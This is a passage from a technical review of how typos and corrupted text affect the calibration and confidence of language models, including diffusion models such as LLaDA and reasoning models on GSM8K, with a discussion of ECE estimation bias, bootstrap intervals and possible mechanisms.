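The last square root is the standard error of the bin's accuracy, and the factor in front is about 0.8. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the whole expression is about 0.31√(*M*/*n*).

| Questions | Expected ECE with 10 bins | Expected ECE with 15 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.070 | 0.086 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
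| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| 4,000 | 0.016 | 0.019 |

The bias is smaller when most answers fall into one or two bins. For BERT on clean text it was at most about 0.01, but that is half of the ECE in the table. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) compared two diffusion models with two ordinary language models, using 200 questions per condition and 15 bins. The ECE of 0.814 for LLaDA on factual questions is far too large to be due to chance. Small ECEs, and small differences between corruption rates, are less reliable with so few questions.

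The bias also changes with severity. *V-ECE* (2026) shows that for this kind of calibration error, the bias disappears once the estimate correctly identifies whether the model is overconfident or underconfident in every bin. Chance differences therefore largely cancel when heavy corruption makes a model clearly overconfident in every bin, but not on clean text, where the model may be almost calibrated. Suppose the true ECE is 0 on clean text and 0.10 on corrupted text. With 400 questions and 10 bins, the measured values might be 0.05 and 0.10, so the measured rise would be half the true one.

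One remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proposes drawing a simulated accuracy for each bin from a normal distribution around the observed one, recalculating ECE, and repeating this many times. The estimated bias is the average simulated ECE minus the original ECE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends corrected estimates for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests based on uncorrected estimates reject well-calibrated models too often. A corrected ECE can be slightly negative, which means that no miscalibration was detected.

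A simpler check, which needs only the confidence values, is to mark each answer right or wrong at random, with its confidence as the probability of being right, and then calculate ECE. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECE values that a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same confidences. A measured ECE inside that range is not evidence of miscalibration.

The binning method matters most when ECE is small. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* calculated ECE with bins of equal width and with bins containing equal numbers of answers. For yes-or-no questions on e-SNLI, the same 300 answers had an ECE of 0.018 with equal widths and 0.034 with equal numbers. On HANS, where the model was badly overconfident, both methods gave 0.278. A study should use the same binning method and number of bins at every corruption rate.

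A comparison across severity levels should also keep the same definition of confidence. In *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Llama 3 had an average ECE of 0.187 with answer-token confidence, and 0.567 when confidence was the lowest token probability in the answer. Llama 3 was much better calibrated than LLaDA under the first definition but worse under the second.

### Starting points and missing baselines

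A model that is already very overconfident may have little room to get worse. If confidence doesn't rise, overconfidence can grow only by as much as accuracy falls. On the factual questions in the comparison by Yadav and colleagues, LLaDA had 18.5% accuracy and 99.9% confidence before any corruption. Even if it had answered every corrupted question wrongly, its ECE could not have risen by as much as 0.19. Llama 3 started with 54.5% accuracy, so its accuracy could fall much further. A smaller rise in ECE for LLaDA would not show that its confidence adjusts better to noise.

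A model that starts out well calibrated can also show a larger rise in calibration error than another model and still end up better calibrated. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested two versions of a decision model on text in capital letters and reported macro-ECE, an average of separate ECE values. Macro-ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260 for the original version and from 0.056 to 0.202 for the fine-tuned one, so the fine-tuned version's error rose more but remained lower. Reporting both the level and the change shows both results.

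Comparisons between models need clean baselines because a model may already be miscalibrated before noise is added. With letter swaps, LLaDA's ECE on the mathematics questions was 0.610, about twice BERT's 0.301 at the highest noise level. But LLaDA's ECE was already 0.428 on clean questions, while BERT's was 0.020 on clean text. BERT's ECE therefore rose more, by 0.281 compared with 0.182 for LLaDA, although the tasks and amounts of noise differ too much for a fair comparison of the models.

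The summary table of Zhang and colleagues averages ECE over all kinds and levels of noise and has no column for clean text. It lists an ECE of 0.133 for BERT on QNLI, a test of whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Some of that error was probably present before any noise was added. When temperature scaling was fitted to clean text, the best temperature was 1.52 on QNLI and 1.03 on the emotion messages. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, so BERT was probably already overconfident on clean QNLI text.

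### Paired bootstrap intervals

With matched pairs, a change can be measured more precisely than with two separate sets of questions. Suppose that on 400 questions, corruption turns 15% of the answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The standard error of the fall is 2.2 percentage points. If the clean and corrupted sets contained different questions, it would be 3.0, and reducing it to 2.2 would take nearly twice as many questions per set.

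The paired bootstrap applies the same idea to all six figures:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some questions will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take the clean answer and the answers at every corruption rate.
3. Recalculate the six figures at each rate, and their changes from clean text.
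4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each change form its interval.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports such intervals for a model with 800 million parameters, using 150 items from each dataset. These are its results for multiple-choice questions with character typos.

| Dataset | Typo rate | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE | 95% interval for the change in ECE |
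|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5% | −0.020 | +0.001 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
| e-SNLI | 10% | −0.067 | +0.008 | −0.03 to 0.06 |
| e-SNLI | 20% | −0.100 | +0.030 | −0.02 to 0.09 |
| HANS | 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| HANS | 10% | −0.027 | +0.060 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| HANS | 20% | −0.133 | +0.069 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Five of the six intervals include zero, but this is weak evidence that calibration did not worsen. On e-SNLI with 20% typos, an overconfident model's ECE would have risen by about 0.10 if its confidence had stayed the same, and the interval extends almost that far. With 150 items, an increase that large is hard to distinguish from no change in calibration.

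None of the model's answers on HANS changed at the 5% typo rate, probably because the text contained no added typos. HANS sentences are short, and 5% of their longer words may have rounded down to zero. The result's apparent precision therefore probably doesn't reflect how typos affect calibration. Reporting the share of words changed at each rate would show which rates added no typos.

Bootstrap intervals don't remove the upward bias of ECE. A resample repeats some questions and omits others, which adds chance differences to those already in the data. For example, in the same audit's clean results, an ECE of 0.018 has an interval from 0.01 to 0.06, most of it above the estimate. When ECE on clean text is subtracted from ECE on corrupted text, the bias cancels only if it is about the same size in both. Correcting ECE for bias within each resample helps, and so does giving an interval for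 overconfidence, which is computed without absolute values or bins.

The intervals also leave out the randomness of the errors themselves, because every resample uses the same misspellings. Yadav and colleagues encountered this problem when testing a method that ranks LLaDA's answers using its internal states. In the main run, the method raised selective AUROC by 0.090, and 99% of the bootstrap resamples showed a gain. Across all four random seeds, the gain averaged 0.073, but with one seed the method lowered selective AUROC by 0.037. They attribute that drop to the settings their procedure chose in that run, not to unusually harsh errors. The main run's bootstrap could not have revealed the problem because it held both the errors and the settings fixed.

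If each question has several corrupted versions, step 2 can pick one of them at random, so the interval also reflects differences between sets of errors. Resampling cannot correct a wrong answer key or show that a result holds for other kinds of text. Six figures at five corruption rates give 30 intervals, and one or two of them would be expected to exclude zero by chance even if corruption had no effect.

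## Whether confidence falls with accuracy

Two experiments on generative models, which write out their answers as text, provide enough data to compare the fall in confidence with the fall in accuracy. In both, typing errors in mathematics questions lowered the model's accuracy by about 19 to 27 percentage points but its average confidence by less than one point. Other studies report only how well confidence ranks answers, or give calibration error on corrupted text but not on clean text.

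### A reasoning model on school mathematics

In the *DisCal* test, one of the two experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured the answer-token confidence of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K with errors in 30% of the words. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer. The standard GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions.

The paper gives no average confidence, but accuracy plus ECE puts it at 0.954 on clean text and 0.949 on corrupted text, provided that the model was overconfident in every bin. Accuracy fell from 0.857 to 0.591, so the ratio of the two falls is

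$$r=\frac{0.954-0.949}{0.857-0.591}\approx 0.02$$

Even this small fall in confidence may not be real. The apparent fall is 0.005, but the ECE on corrupted text had a standard deviation of 0.007 over five trials. The confidence of 0.954 on clean text is also an upper bound. If the model was underconfident in some bins on clean text, its confidence on that text was below 0.954 and may not have fallen at all.

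The study covers several other models, but only on corrupted text. The table gives the ECE and selective AUROC of their uncorrected answer-token confidence when 30% of words are altered. SVAMP contains elementary arithmetic problems, and AIME contains competition problems.

| Model | SVAMP (ECE / AUROC) | GSM8K (ECE / AUROC) | AIME (ECE / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.25 / 0.66 | 0.34 / 0.60 | 0.45 / 0.69 |
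| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.16 / 0.47 | 0.23 / 0.52 | 0.44 / 0.58 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.27 / 0.64 | 0.36 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.69 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 0.20 / 0.65 | 0.27 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.62 |

ECE is highest on AIME for every model, but this doesn't show that typos do the most damage on hard problems, because hard problems produce overconfidence on clean text too. Michael and colleagues found that, without typos, commercial models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Much of the 0.47 ECE on AIME was probably there before typos were added. The same is probably true of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had an ECE of 0.77 on the corrupted AIME problems. An overconfident model can only reach 0.77 if it gets fewer than a quarter of the answers right, and competition problems are hard for this model even without typos.

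One of the paper's printed examples has the same difficulty. The question begins "Jsh decides to try flipping a house", and the missing "o" is its only typo. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The model's first answer was a profit of $65,000, with an answer-token confidence of 0.95, and five attempts produced four different answers. The right answer is $70,000. However, the question is ambiguous about what the 150% applies to, and the attempts differ on that point. The typo doesn't affect this ambiguity, so the model may well have been as confident and wrong with the name spelled correctly.

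When Zhang and colleagues mixed different kinds of edit within each question, ECE was 0.40 for DeepSeek 7B, 0.34 for DeepSeek 14B and 0.28 for GLM-Z1-9B, and selective AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.59. They don't name the dataset. If it was GSM8K, mixing the edits raised ECE by 0.04 to 0.07 and changed selective AUROC little.

### Diffusion models and two controls

The other experiment with enough data for a ratio used LLaDA, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with every position in the answer hidden and predicts them all at once. It keeps the most probable predictions, predicts the remaining positions again, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Its answer-token confidence uses the probability each token had when the model kept it.

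Yadav and colleagues tested LLaDA on 400 GSM8K questions, both clean and with swapped letters at a severity setting of 15%. Swapping letters reduced accuracy by 18.7 percentage points but average confidence by only 0.6. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 18.2 points, nearly as much as accuracy fell.

The swaps also altered numbers, so the fall in accuracy is less trustworthy than the one in *DisCal*. But even if the true fall were half as large, the ratio would be only 0.06. LLaDA's accuracy was 33% on the 114 questions that a Llama model judged to have kept their meaning, compared with 37% on the full set. This is weak evidence that altered numbers did not cause most of the fall, because the judge was unreliable.

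The study ran the same test on a second diffusion model, DREAM 7B, and on two ordinary left-to-right models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For these comparisons, it reports the models' confidence in their wrong answers. The middle column below uses a cutoff that keeps roughly the most confident 80% of answers. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, about 80% of the wrong answers would pass it.

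| Model | Wrong answers with confidence above 0.95, clean → corrupted | Wrong answers among the 80% kept, clean → corrupted | Selective AUROC, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 100% → 99% | 74% → 78% | 0.666 → 0.575 |
| DREAM 7B | 78% → 18% | 72% → 78% | 0.565 → 0.540 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 2% | 55% → 75% | 0.741 → 0.628 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8% → 9% | 72% → 76% | 0.624 → 0.612 |

DREAM's confidence did fall. On clean text, 78% of its wrong answers had confidence above 0.95, compared with 18% on corrupted text. But its selective AUROC stayed close to chance, so its confidence must have fallen about as much on right answers as on wrong ones. How far it fell is unknown, because a drop from 0.96 to 0.94 would be enough to put an answer below 0.95. The paper doesn't give DREAM's accuracy, so we can't tell whether its confidence fell too little, too much or by the right amount.

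Counting only errors above 0.95 confidence also understates Llama 3's overconfidence. On corrupted text, only 2% of its errors were above that level, compared with 99% of LLaDA's, but most of the rest were only a little below it. Llama 3's average confidence was 0.887 on wrong answers and 0.901 on right ones, or about 0.89 overall, while only 31.5% of its answers were right. It was therefore overconfident by about 58 percentage points, against 61 for LLaDA. The paper gives neither accuracy nor average confidence on clean text for Llama 3 or Qwen, so the ratio can't be calculated for either model.

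### Scale and ranking

LLaDA's confidence exceeded its accuracy by more on corrupted text, and its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right. Its average confidence was only 0.0022 higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Temperature scaling can reduce overconfidence without making confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. When Yadav and colleagues applied it to LLaDA's answers to corrupted questions, the share of errors with confidence above 0.95 fell from 99.2% to 0.4%, but selective AUROC stayed at 0.575. Discarding the less confident half of LLaDA's answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 37.2% to 42.5%.

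Yadav and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that noise harms diffusion models' ability to rank their answers more than it harms ordinary models'. The average AUROC of the two diffusion models was 0.068 below that of the two ordinary models on clean text and 0.063 below it on corrupted text, so noise did not widen the gap. Llama 3's AUROC fell the most of the four, by 0.113, but was still the highest on corrupted text because it had started so far ahead. Its lead there was statistically significant over DREAM but not over LLaDA. With 400 questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, so the small losses of Qwen and DREAM could be due to chance.

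Some loss of ranking is to be expected even if typos have no effect on confidence at all. Suppose that a share *e* of the answers is wrong on clean text, and that typos make a further share *d* wrong. Suppose also that these new errors strike right answers at random, and that every answer keeps the confidence it had. The new wrong answers then look exactly like right ones. If *A* is the selective AUROC on clean text, the value on corrupted text is

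$$A'=\frac{eA+\tfrac{1}{2}d}{e+d}$$

For LLaDA, *e* is 0.440, *d* is 0.187 and *A* is 0.666, which gives 0.617. The measured value was 0.575 in the main run and 0.600 on average over four sets of random errors. Most of LLaDA's loss of ranking is therefore about what one would expect if typos did not affect its confidence.

The effect is larger for a model that is accurate on clean text, because typos then cause most of its errors. DeepSeek 7B got 14.3% of the clean GSM8K questions wrong and a further 26.6% wrong after corruption. Even if its confidence had ranked the clean answers perfectly, the formula would give an AUROC of only 0.675 on corrupted text. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.577, which the formula gives if the clean AUROC was 0.72. They don't report the clean value, so this match is only a plausibility check.

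The type of error can also affect the scale of confidence and its ranking of answers differently. In *DisCal*, replaced and inserted characters produced by far the highest ECE on GSM8K, but confidence ranked the answers better with these errors than with the milder ones.

| Kind of error, 30% of words | ECE on GSM8K | Selective AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Insertion | 0.49 | 0.69 |
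| Deletion | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Swap | 0.15 | 0.59 |

Zhang and colleagues don't say which model produced these results. On SVAMP and AIME the ECE values follow much the same pattern, but AUROC differs little between the kinds of error, so the better ranking on GSM8K may be specific to that dataset. Replacements are the most harmful kind of error by ECE, but swaps are the most harmful by AUROC.

### Stated confidence

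There is less evidence about the confidence that models write out when asked. Some of it comes from the *DisCal* paper's results for a method called self-critique. Zhang and colleagues gave each model a question and the answer it had produced, asked it to check its reasoning for problems, and had it write a confidence from 0 to 100. On corrupted GSM8K questions, DeepSeek 7B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.316 and a selective AUROC of 0.61. Its answer-token confidence was slightly worse on both measures. Across four models and three datasets, stated confidence had a lower ECE than answer-token confidence in nine of the 12 comparisons and a better selective AUROC in seven.

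These tests have no clean baseline either, but the available figures limit how far DeepSeek 7B's stated confidence can have fallen. If the model was overconfident in every bin and as accurate as in the main test, its stated confidence on corrupted questions averaged about 0.591 + 0.316 = 0.91. Confidence can't exceed 1, so it fell by at most 0.09 from its clean level, while accuracy fell by 0.27. The ratio of the fall in confidence to the fall in accuracy was therefore at most 0.35.

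In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) asked two older models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative and to state their confidence. They used the original reviews and the versions in AdvGLUE, a collection of texts that other researchers had altered with typos and in other ways to make models fail. The models were less accurate on the altered reviews, but their stated confidence fell by at most 5%. Confidence should fall when more answers are wrong, so this stability, which Obadinma and Zhu describe as robustness, is a fault for a reader who relies on the stated confidence.

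They also searched for typos that would lower a model's stated confidence, using 200 questions from each of three datasets. Random typos would probably lower confidence less, so the results are best read as a rough upper limit. When the models gave just an answer and a percentage, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell by only one or two points on each dataset. Llama 3's fell from 87.1% to 80.8% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 73% of the answers it had originally got right changed. A 6-point fall is small beside that many lost answers. The paper doesn't report accuracy after the typos, and some wrong answers probably became right, so the fall in confidence can't be compared exactly with the fall in accuracy.

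How the model was asked for its confidence made a large difference. When GPT-3.5 had to state a confidence for each step of its reasoning and then an overall one, its confidence started lower and fell further. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps to answer, the average drop was about 30 points. This shows that stated confidence can change a lot when the spelling changes. It doesn't show that this prompt makes confidence track accuracy, because the search selected typos for their effect on confidence, not on correctness.

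### Agreement among samples

Agreement among sampled answers seems to respond more to errors in the text than the other sources of confidence do. Zhang and colleagues had a model answer each question five times and calculated the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when all five agree and 0.50 when four agree and one differs. When the share of altered words rose from 10% to 30%, average entropy rose from 0.24 to 0.42 on GSM8K and from 0.75 to 0.83 on AIME. Higher entropy means more scattered answers, so agreement must generally have fallen.

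Neither figure shows whether agreement fell enough, because the paper doesn't report average agreement or its value on clean text. On GSM8K with 30% of words altered, agreement had an ECE of 0.14 for DeepSeek 7B, compared with 0.36 for answer-token confidence. Some of that advantage may also exist on clean text, where agreement is often the best-calibrated source of confidence.

### Where confidence does fall

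The better examples of confidence falling with accuracy come from classifiers with a fixed list of answers. BERT's implied confidence fell about a fifth as much as its accuracy over the first two noise levels and about half as much over the whole series. The small decision model in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* may have done better still. In a second answer format, its accuracy fell by 0.120 with 20% character typos, while its ECE rose by 0.038, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.09. But Brom found that a few typos could reverse confident decisions of such models, with no sign of this in their confidence beforehand.

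The fixed list of answers may explain this, because a classifier reads the damaged text and scores the options directly, whereas a generative model's confidence in its answer tokens also depends on everything it has written before the answer. But the classifiers also differed from the generative models in task, size and kind of training, and no experiment has compared scoring fixed options with generating an answer in one model on the same corrupted questions.

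Confidence that falls too much is rare in this literature. The clearest candidate is Llama 3's stated confidence on StrategyQA, which fell from an average of 43.2% to 20.3% in Obadinma and Zhu's search. StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would be right about half the time, and 20% is probably too low. Even the 43% on clean text is odd, because a model that gives its answer less than an even chance should choose the other one. This looks more like poor handling of percentages than an overreaction to typos, and Obadinma and Zhu chose the typos to lower the stated confidence. DREAM may be another case, but no one has published its accuracy.

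### Models and sources without measurements

The table shows which tests of generative models compared clean with corrupted text and which used corrupted text alone.

| Source of confidence | Clean and corrupted text | Corrupted text only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token confidence, left-to-right models | DeepSeek 7B; Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for ranking and confident errors only | Skywork 7B, GLM 9B, DeepSeek 14B and 32B, Qwen 2.5 32B |
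| Answer-token confidence, diffusion models | LLaDA 8B; DREAM 7B for ranking and confident errors only | None |
| Stated confidence | Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, on text altered to lower accuracy or confidence | Skywork 7B, GLM 9B, DeepSeek 7B and 14B |
| Agreement among samples | None | Skywork 7B, GLM 9B, DeepSeek 7B and 14B, LLaDA 8B |

The largest gap is in research on the models people use most. No published study appears to have measured how random typos change the confidence of a frontier model released in 2026, using any source of confidence. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that commercial frontier models were about as susceptible to altered inputs as open ones, and that changes to the surface form of the text had the largest effect, but these results are about performance, not confidence. Many of the GPT-5 runs also used its minimal thinking mode, which probably understates how well the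 model can cope.

The nearest evidence on confidence comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Obadinma and Zhu used a search that combined typos with other small edits, which lowered GPT-4o's average stated confidence by 6.6 points and Llama 3 70B's by 4.2. Because a search chose these edits, the results don't indicate how an ordinary misspelled message would affect a newer model. Applying the ratios of 0.02 and 0.03 to newer models would be a guess. Those models might lose so little accuracy to typos that they would stay nearly as well calibrated even if their confidence didn't change at all.

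*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with their quantized versions, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory, on text with keyboard typos, inserted characters and emojis. The quantized versions could give more reliable uncertainty estimates than the originals while performing about as well. This compares two versions of a model on noisy text, so it doesn't measure how far either one's confidence fell when the noise was added.

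The tasks are also narrow, since both ratios come from the same collection of school mathematics problems in English. Both use answer-token confidence. For stated confidence and for agreement among samples, a simple experiment is missing that would compare average confidence and accuracy on the same questions with and without random typos.

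## Why confidence can stay high

Typos in school mathematics questions made DeepSeek 7B and LLaDA much less accurate but hardly changed their confidence. One possible reason is that the model silently turns the misspelled question into a coherent but different one, and its confidence reflects how well the solution fits that new question. Another is that answer-token confidence is computed after the model has written its reasoning, which has already settled the answer. A third is that the model, trained on mostly clean text, never learned to lower its confidence on damaged text. All three could be true of the same model, and the evidence for each is incomplete.

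### How models recover misspelled words

A model can silently repair text only if it can work out which words the writer meant. A scrambled English word usually contains enough information to identify the original. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, sorted the inner letters of every word in a large collection of British English, keeping the first and last letters in place. Of about 1.09 million distinct words, only 1,372 became identical to another word.

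Some of those words are very common, though. "From" becomes identical to "form", and "three" to "there", which could matter in a mathematics question. Context usually shows which word was meant. When Sperduti and Moreo hid the ambiguous words in 2.55 million sentences, BERT chose the right candidate 96.6% of the time. The rest of each sentence was clean, so the task was easier than reading a question full of typos.

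Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the recovered words inside a newer model, Llama 2 7B. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer updates. The researchers made one small spelling error in each word and checked whether the hidden state of its last token was closer to the model's entry for the correct word than to any other entry. This was true of about 40% of the misspelled words at the best layer, about halfway through the model, and of about two thirds in at least one layer.

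When Kaplan and colleagues cut correctly spelled words into unusual pieces, more than 80% matched at the best layer, a higher rate than for misspelled words. The unfamiliar pieces therefore explain only part of the damage from typos. A failed match doesn't prove that the model misread the word, because the model may store the meaning in a form that this method can't detect.

Heavier scrambling makes recovery less complete. *Word Form Matters* (Wang et al., 2025) compared the hidden states of scrambled and original words in three Llama models, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Similarity was close to 1 by the last layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing the rest of the sentence made little difference, but every test word had at least ten letters, and long words contain more clues to their identity than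 a short word like "there".

In the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, the similarity of heavily scrambled words rose and then fell in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model reinterprets such words as unrelated ones. This would naturally lead to confident misreadings. However, the later layers also prepare the next-word prediction, which could lower the similarity without any misreading.

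The parts of a model that repair typos are harder to find. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, "cygnet". They identified the neurons that responded most to typos and switched off the top 0.5%. In a small Gemma model, accuracy on misspelled definitions fell from 86% to 73%. Accuracy on clean definitions fell even more, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons are not specialised for repairing typos.

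Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, ran models on clean and corrupted versions of the same input, then copied hidden states from the clean run into the corrupted one. In the early layers, copying the states at the corrupted words had the largest effect on the right answer's score. In later layers, copying had more effect at the intact words, and finally at the position where the answer begins. They saw the same pattern in small models trained only on clean number sequences, so a model can learn to recover from errors without being trained on them. None of these five studies measured the calibration of the models' answers.

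### Whether models answer a different question

Yadav and colleagues propose that silent repair explains LLaDA's high confidence. If a model misreads "sels eahc box for €5" as meaning that all the boxes together sell for €5, the answer €5 follows with near certainty. High confidence would then be reasonable for the question the model solved, but not for the one the user asked.

To test this idea, they asked the model to cleanly rewrite each corrupted GSM8K question it had answered wrongly, then solve the rewritten version. The table gives the results for wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9.

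| | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 232 | 93 |
| Numbers from the clean question that appear in the rewritten one | 74% | 69% |
| Second answer is right | 23% | 23% |
| Second answer repeats the original error | 27% | 27% |
| Second answer is wrong in a new way | 50% | 50% |

Under silent repair, the second answer should repeat the original error, but this happened only 27% of the time. Even those repeats may not reflect repair, because a model that made an arithmetic mistake could make the same mistake again. There was no control in which errors on clean questions went through the same two steps. If those errors recurred at the same rate, the repeats would not be evidence of repair.

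The letter swaps also altered numbers, which further complicates the result. A model that takes an altered number as written solves a different question without correcting the error.

LLaDA's results on clean text are a bigger problem for this explanation. The model got 44% of the clean questions wrong, all with confidence above 0.95, even though there were no misspellings to repair. Silent repair may still explain why some answers became wrong when misspellings were added.

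Only about 2% of Llama 3's errors had a confidence above 0.95, on both clean and corrupted text. By this measure, Llama 3 was less confident in its errors than LLaDA even on clean text. The difference between the models is therefore not a response to noise, although Yadav and colleagues also argue that it shows Llama 3's confidence reflects the need for repair.

Some indirect evidence supports a sudden switch between readings. Garg and Beck moved hidden states in steps from their clean values to their corrupted ones and compared the right answer's score at each step with a straight-line prediction from the clean values. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was accurate for all questions. At the end, it was off by about eight times as much for questions the model got wrong as for those it got right. An abrupt change fits a switch to another reading, but wrong answers usually involve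 a larger drop in the right answer's score anyway, which may explain part of the difference.

### Confidence after the reasoning

A model that reasons before answering can reach different answers by different routes. Let *q* be the question, *r* a possible piece of reasoning and *a* an answer. The probability of the answer over all possible reasoning is

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r)$$

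Answer-token confidence measures only the last factor, adjusted for the answer's length, for the one piece of reasoning the model wrote. If that reasoning ends with "the profit is $65,000", the model will almost certainly repeat that number as its final answer. The uncertainty lies in *P*(*r* | *q*), the probability that the model would reason this way. Agreement among samples captures this uncertainty because the model reasons from scratch for each sample.

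The two examples printed by Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation well. The dice question asks how much more likely, as a percentage, Jerry is to roll above 3 than to roll two even numbers in a row. The probabilities are 50% and 25%. The model's answers of 25% give the difference in percentage points, and its answers of 100% give the relative increase, since 50% is twice 25%.

The model's first answer, 25%, had an answer-token confidence of 0.9995. If each line of reasoning leads almost surely to one answer, the probability of answering 25% across all lines of reasoning is closer to 0.6, the share of attempts that gave that answer. The answer key accepts only 25%, although "100% more likely" is at least as natural a reading. The four typos, including "numbre" and "htan", don't affect this ambiguity.

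In the house-flipping question, the model's attempts differed in what they applied the 150% to and in whether they treated it as the increase in value or the new value. The model's four different answers correspond to the four possible combinations.

| | New value is 150% of the base | Value rises by 150% of the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base is the purchase price, $80,000 | Loss of $10,000 | Profit of $70,000 (two attempts) |
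| Base is the price plus repairs, $130,000 | Profit of $65,000 | Profit of $195,000 |

Every attempt used the right amounts of money, and the model's confidence in its first answer was 0.95. Zhang and colleagues don't print any attempts at the clean version of either example, so the examples show that answer-token confidence can be high even when attempts disagree, but they don't show that typos caused the disagreement.

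Five clean attempts would be too few to settle this. If the model answered the clean dice question with 100% in 40% of attempts and 25% in the rest, there would be about an 8% chance of getting 25% in all five. A hundred attempts at each version would be enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points.

Results from whole datasets also support the idea that answer-token confidence misses uncertainty about the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues compared agreement among samples with answer-token confidence on corrupted questions, using their four main models and three datasets. Agreement had a lower ECE in all 12 comparisons and a higher selective AUROC in 11. Yadav and colleagues found that, for LLaDA on corrupted questions, one extra answer per question raised selective AUROC from 0.575 to 0.711, and ten raised it to 0.842.

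This explanation doesn't cover BERT, which writes no reasoning but whose confidence also fell too little. It fits LLaDA only partly, because LLaDA fills in an answer's positions in order of confidence and so can produce a final number before the reasoning that leads to it.

The way LLaDA generates text could also keep its confidence high by itself, because it records each token's probability when that token is among the most certain ones left. Yadav and colleagues reply that this procedure is the same for clean and corrupted questions, so it can't produce a difference between them. But a procedure that always selects high values could hide a real fall in confidence, which would explain why confidence barely differs. This can't be the complete explanation, because DREAM also fills in the most certain positions first, and its confidence did fall.

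A more direct test would keep the reasoning and answer fixed and change only the spelling of the question. If the model's confidence in the answer tokens stayed the same, the written reasoning would be largely shielding it from the typos. If it fell, it would still depend on the question itself.

### Training on mostly clean text

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, and the usual training loss doesn't reward high confidence for its own sake. Suppose that a certain token comes next with probability *p*, and the model gives it probability *c*. The expected loss is

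$$-p\log c-(1-p)\log(1-c)$$

The expected training loss is lowest when the probability the model assigns, *c*, equals the true probability, *p*. Minimising it therefore encourages calibrated probabilities on text like the training data, but much less so on text that is rare there. A model may even learn from its training data to ignore typos, because people usually answer a misspelled question as if it were spelled correctly.

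BERT's results fit this explanation, because it was well calibrated on clean messages and overconfident on misspelled ones. LLaDA's results fit it less well, because a lack of misspelled training text can't explain why LLaDA was already badly overconfident on clean mathematics questions.

Yadav and colleagues tried to make LLaDA more robust by training it to give the same predictions for a corrupted question as the original model gave for the clean one. Those clean predictions were overconfident, so the training taught the model to be overconfident on misspelled text too. Accuracy on corrupted questions rose from 37.2% to 40.5%, but ECE fell only from 0.610 to 0.581. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence rose slightly, from about 0.982 to 0.986.

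That experiment changed a finished model, so it doesn't show what happened in LLaDA's original training. Small models trained from scratch would be better suited to this question. Garg and Beck trained one on clean number sequences, and its accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the positions were corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, its accuracy didn't fall to 50% until 90% of the positions were corrupted. They did not measure calibration, but repeating the experiment with confidence recorded would show whether training on corrupted sequences also improves it.

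### What the hidden states contain

LLaDA's hidden states carry clear information about errors in the question. Yadav and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input, to separate clean questions from corrupted ones. It did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.997. Yet LLaDA's average confidence fell by less than 0.01 when questions were corrupted.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports a similar signal in four left-to-right models. Lee and Lee trained a probe on three kinds of Korean typo and tested it on a fourth kind in a different set of questions. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.905 to 0.943 across the models. Typos shifted the hidden states in much the same direction whether the model's answer was right or wrong, which suggests that the signal reflects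 the spelling rather than the chance of a wrong answer. Lee and Lee measured accuracy but not confidence.

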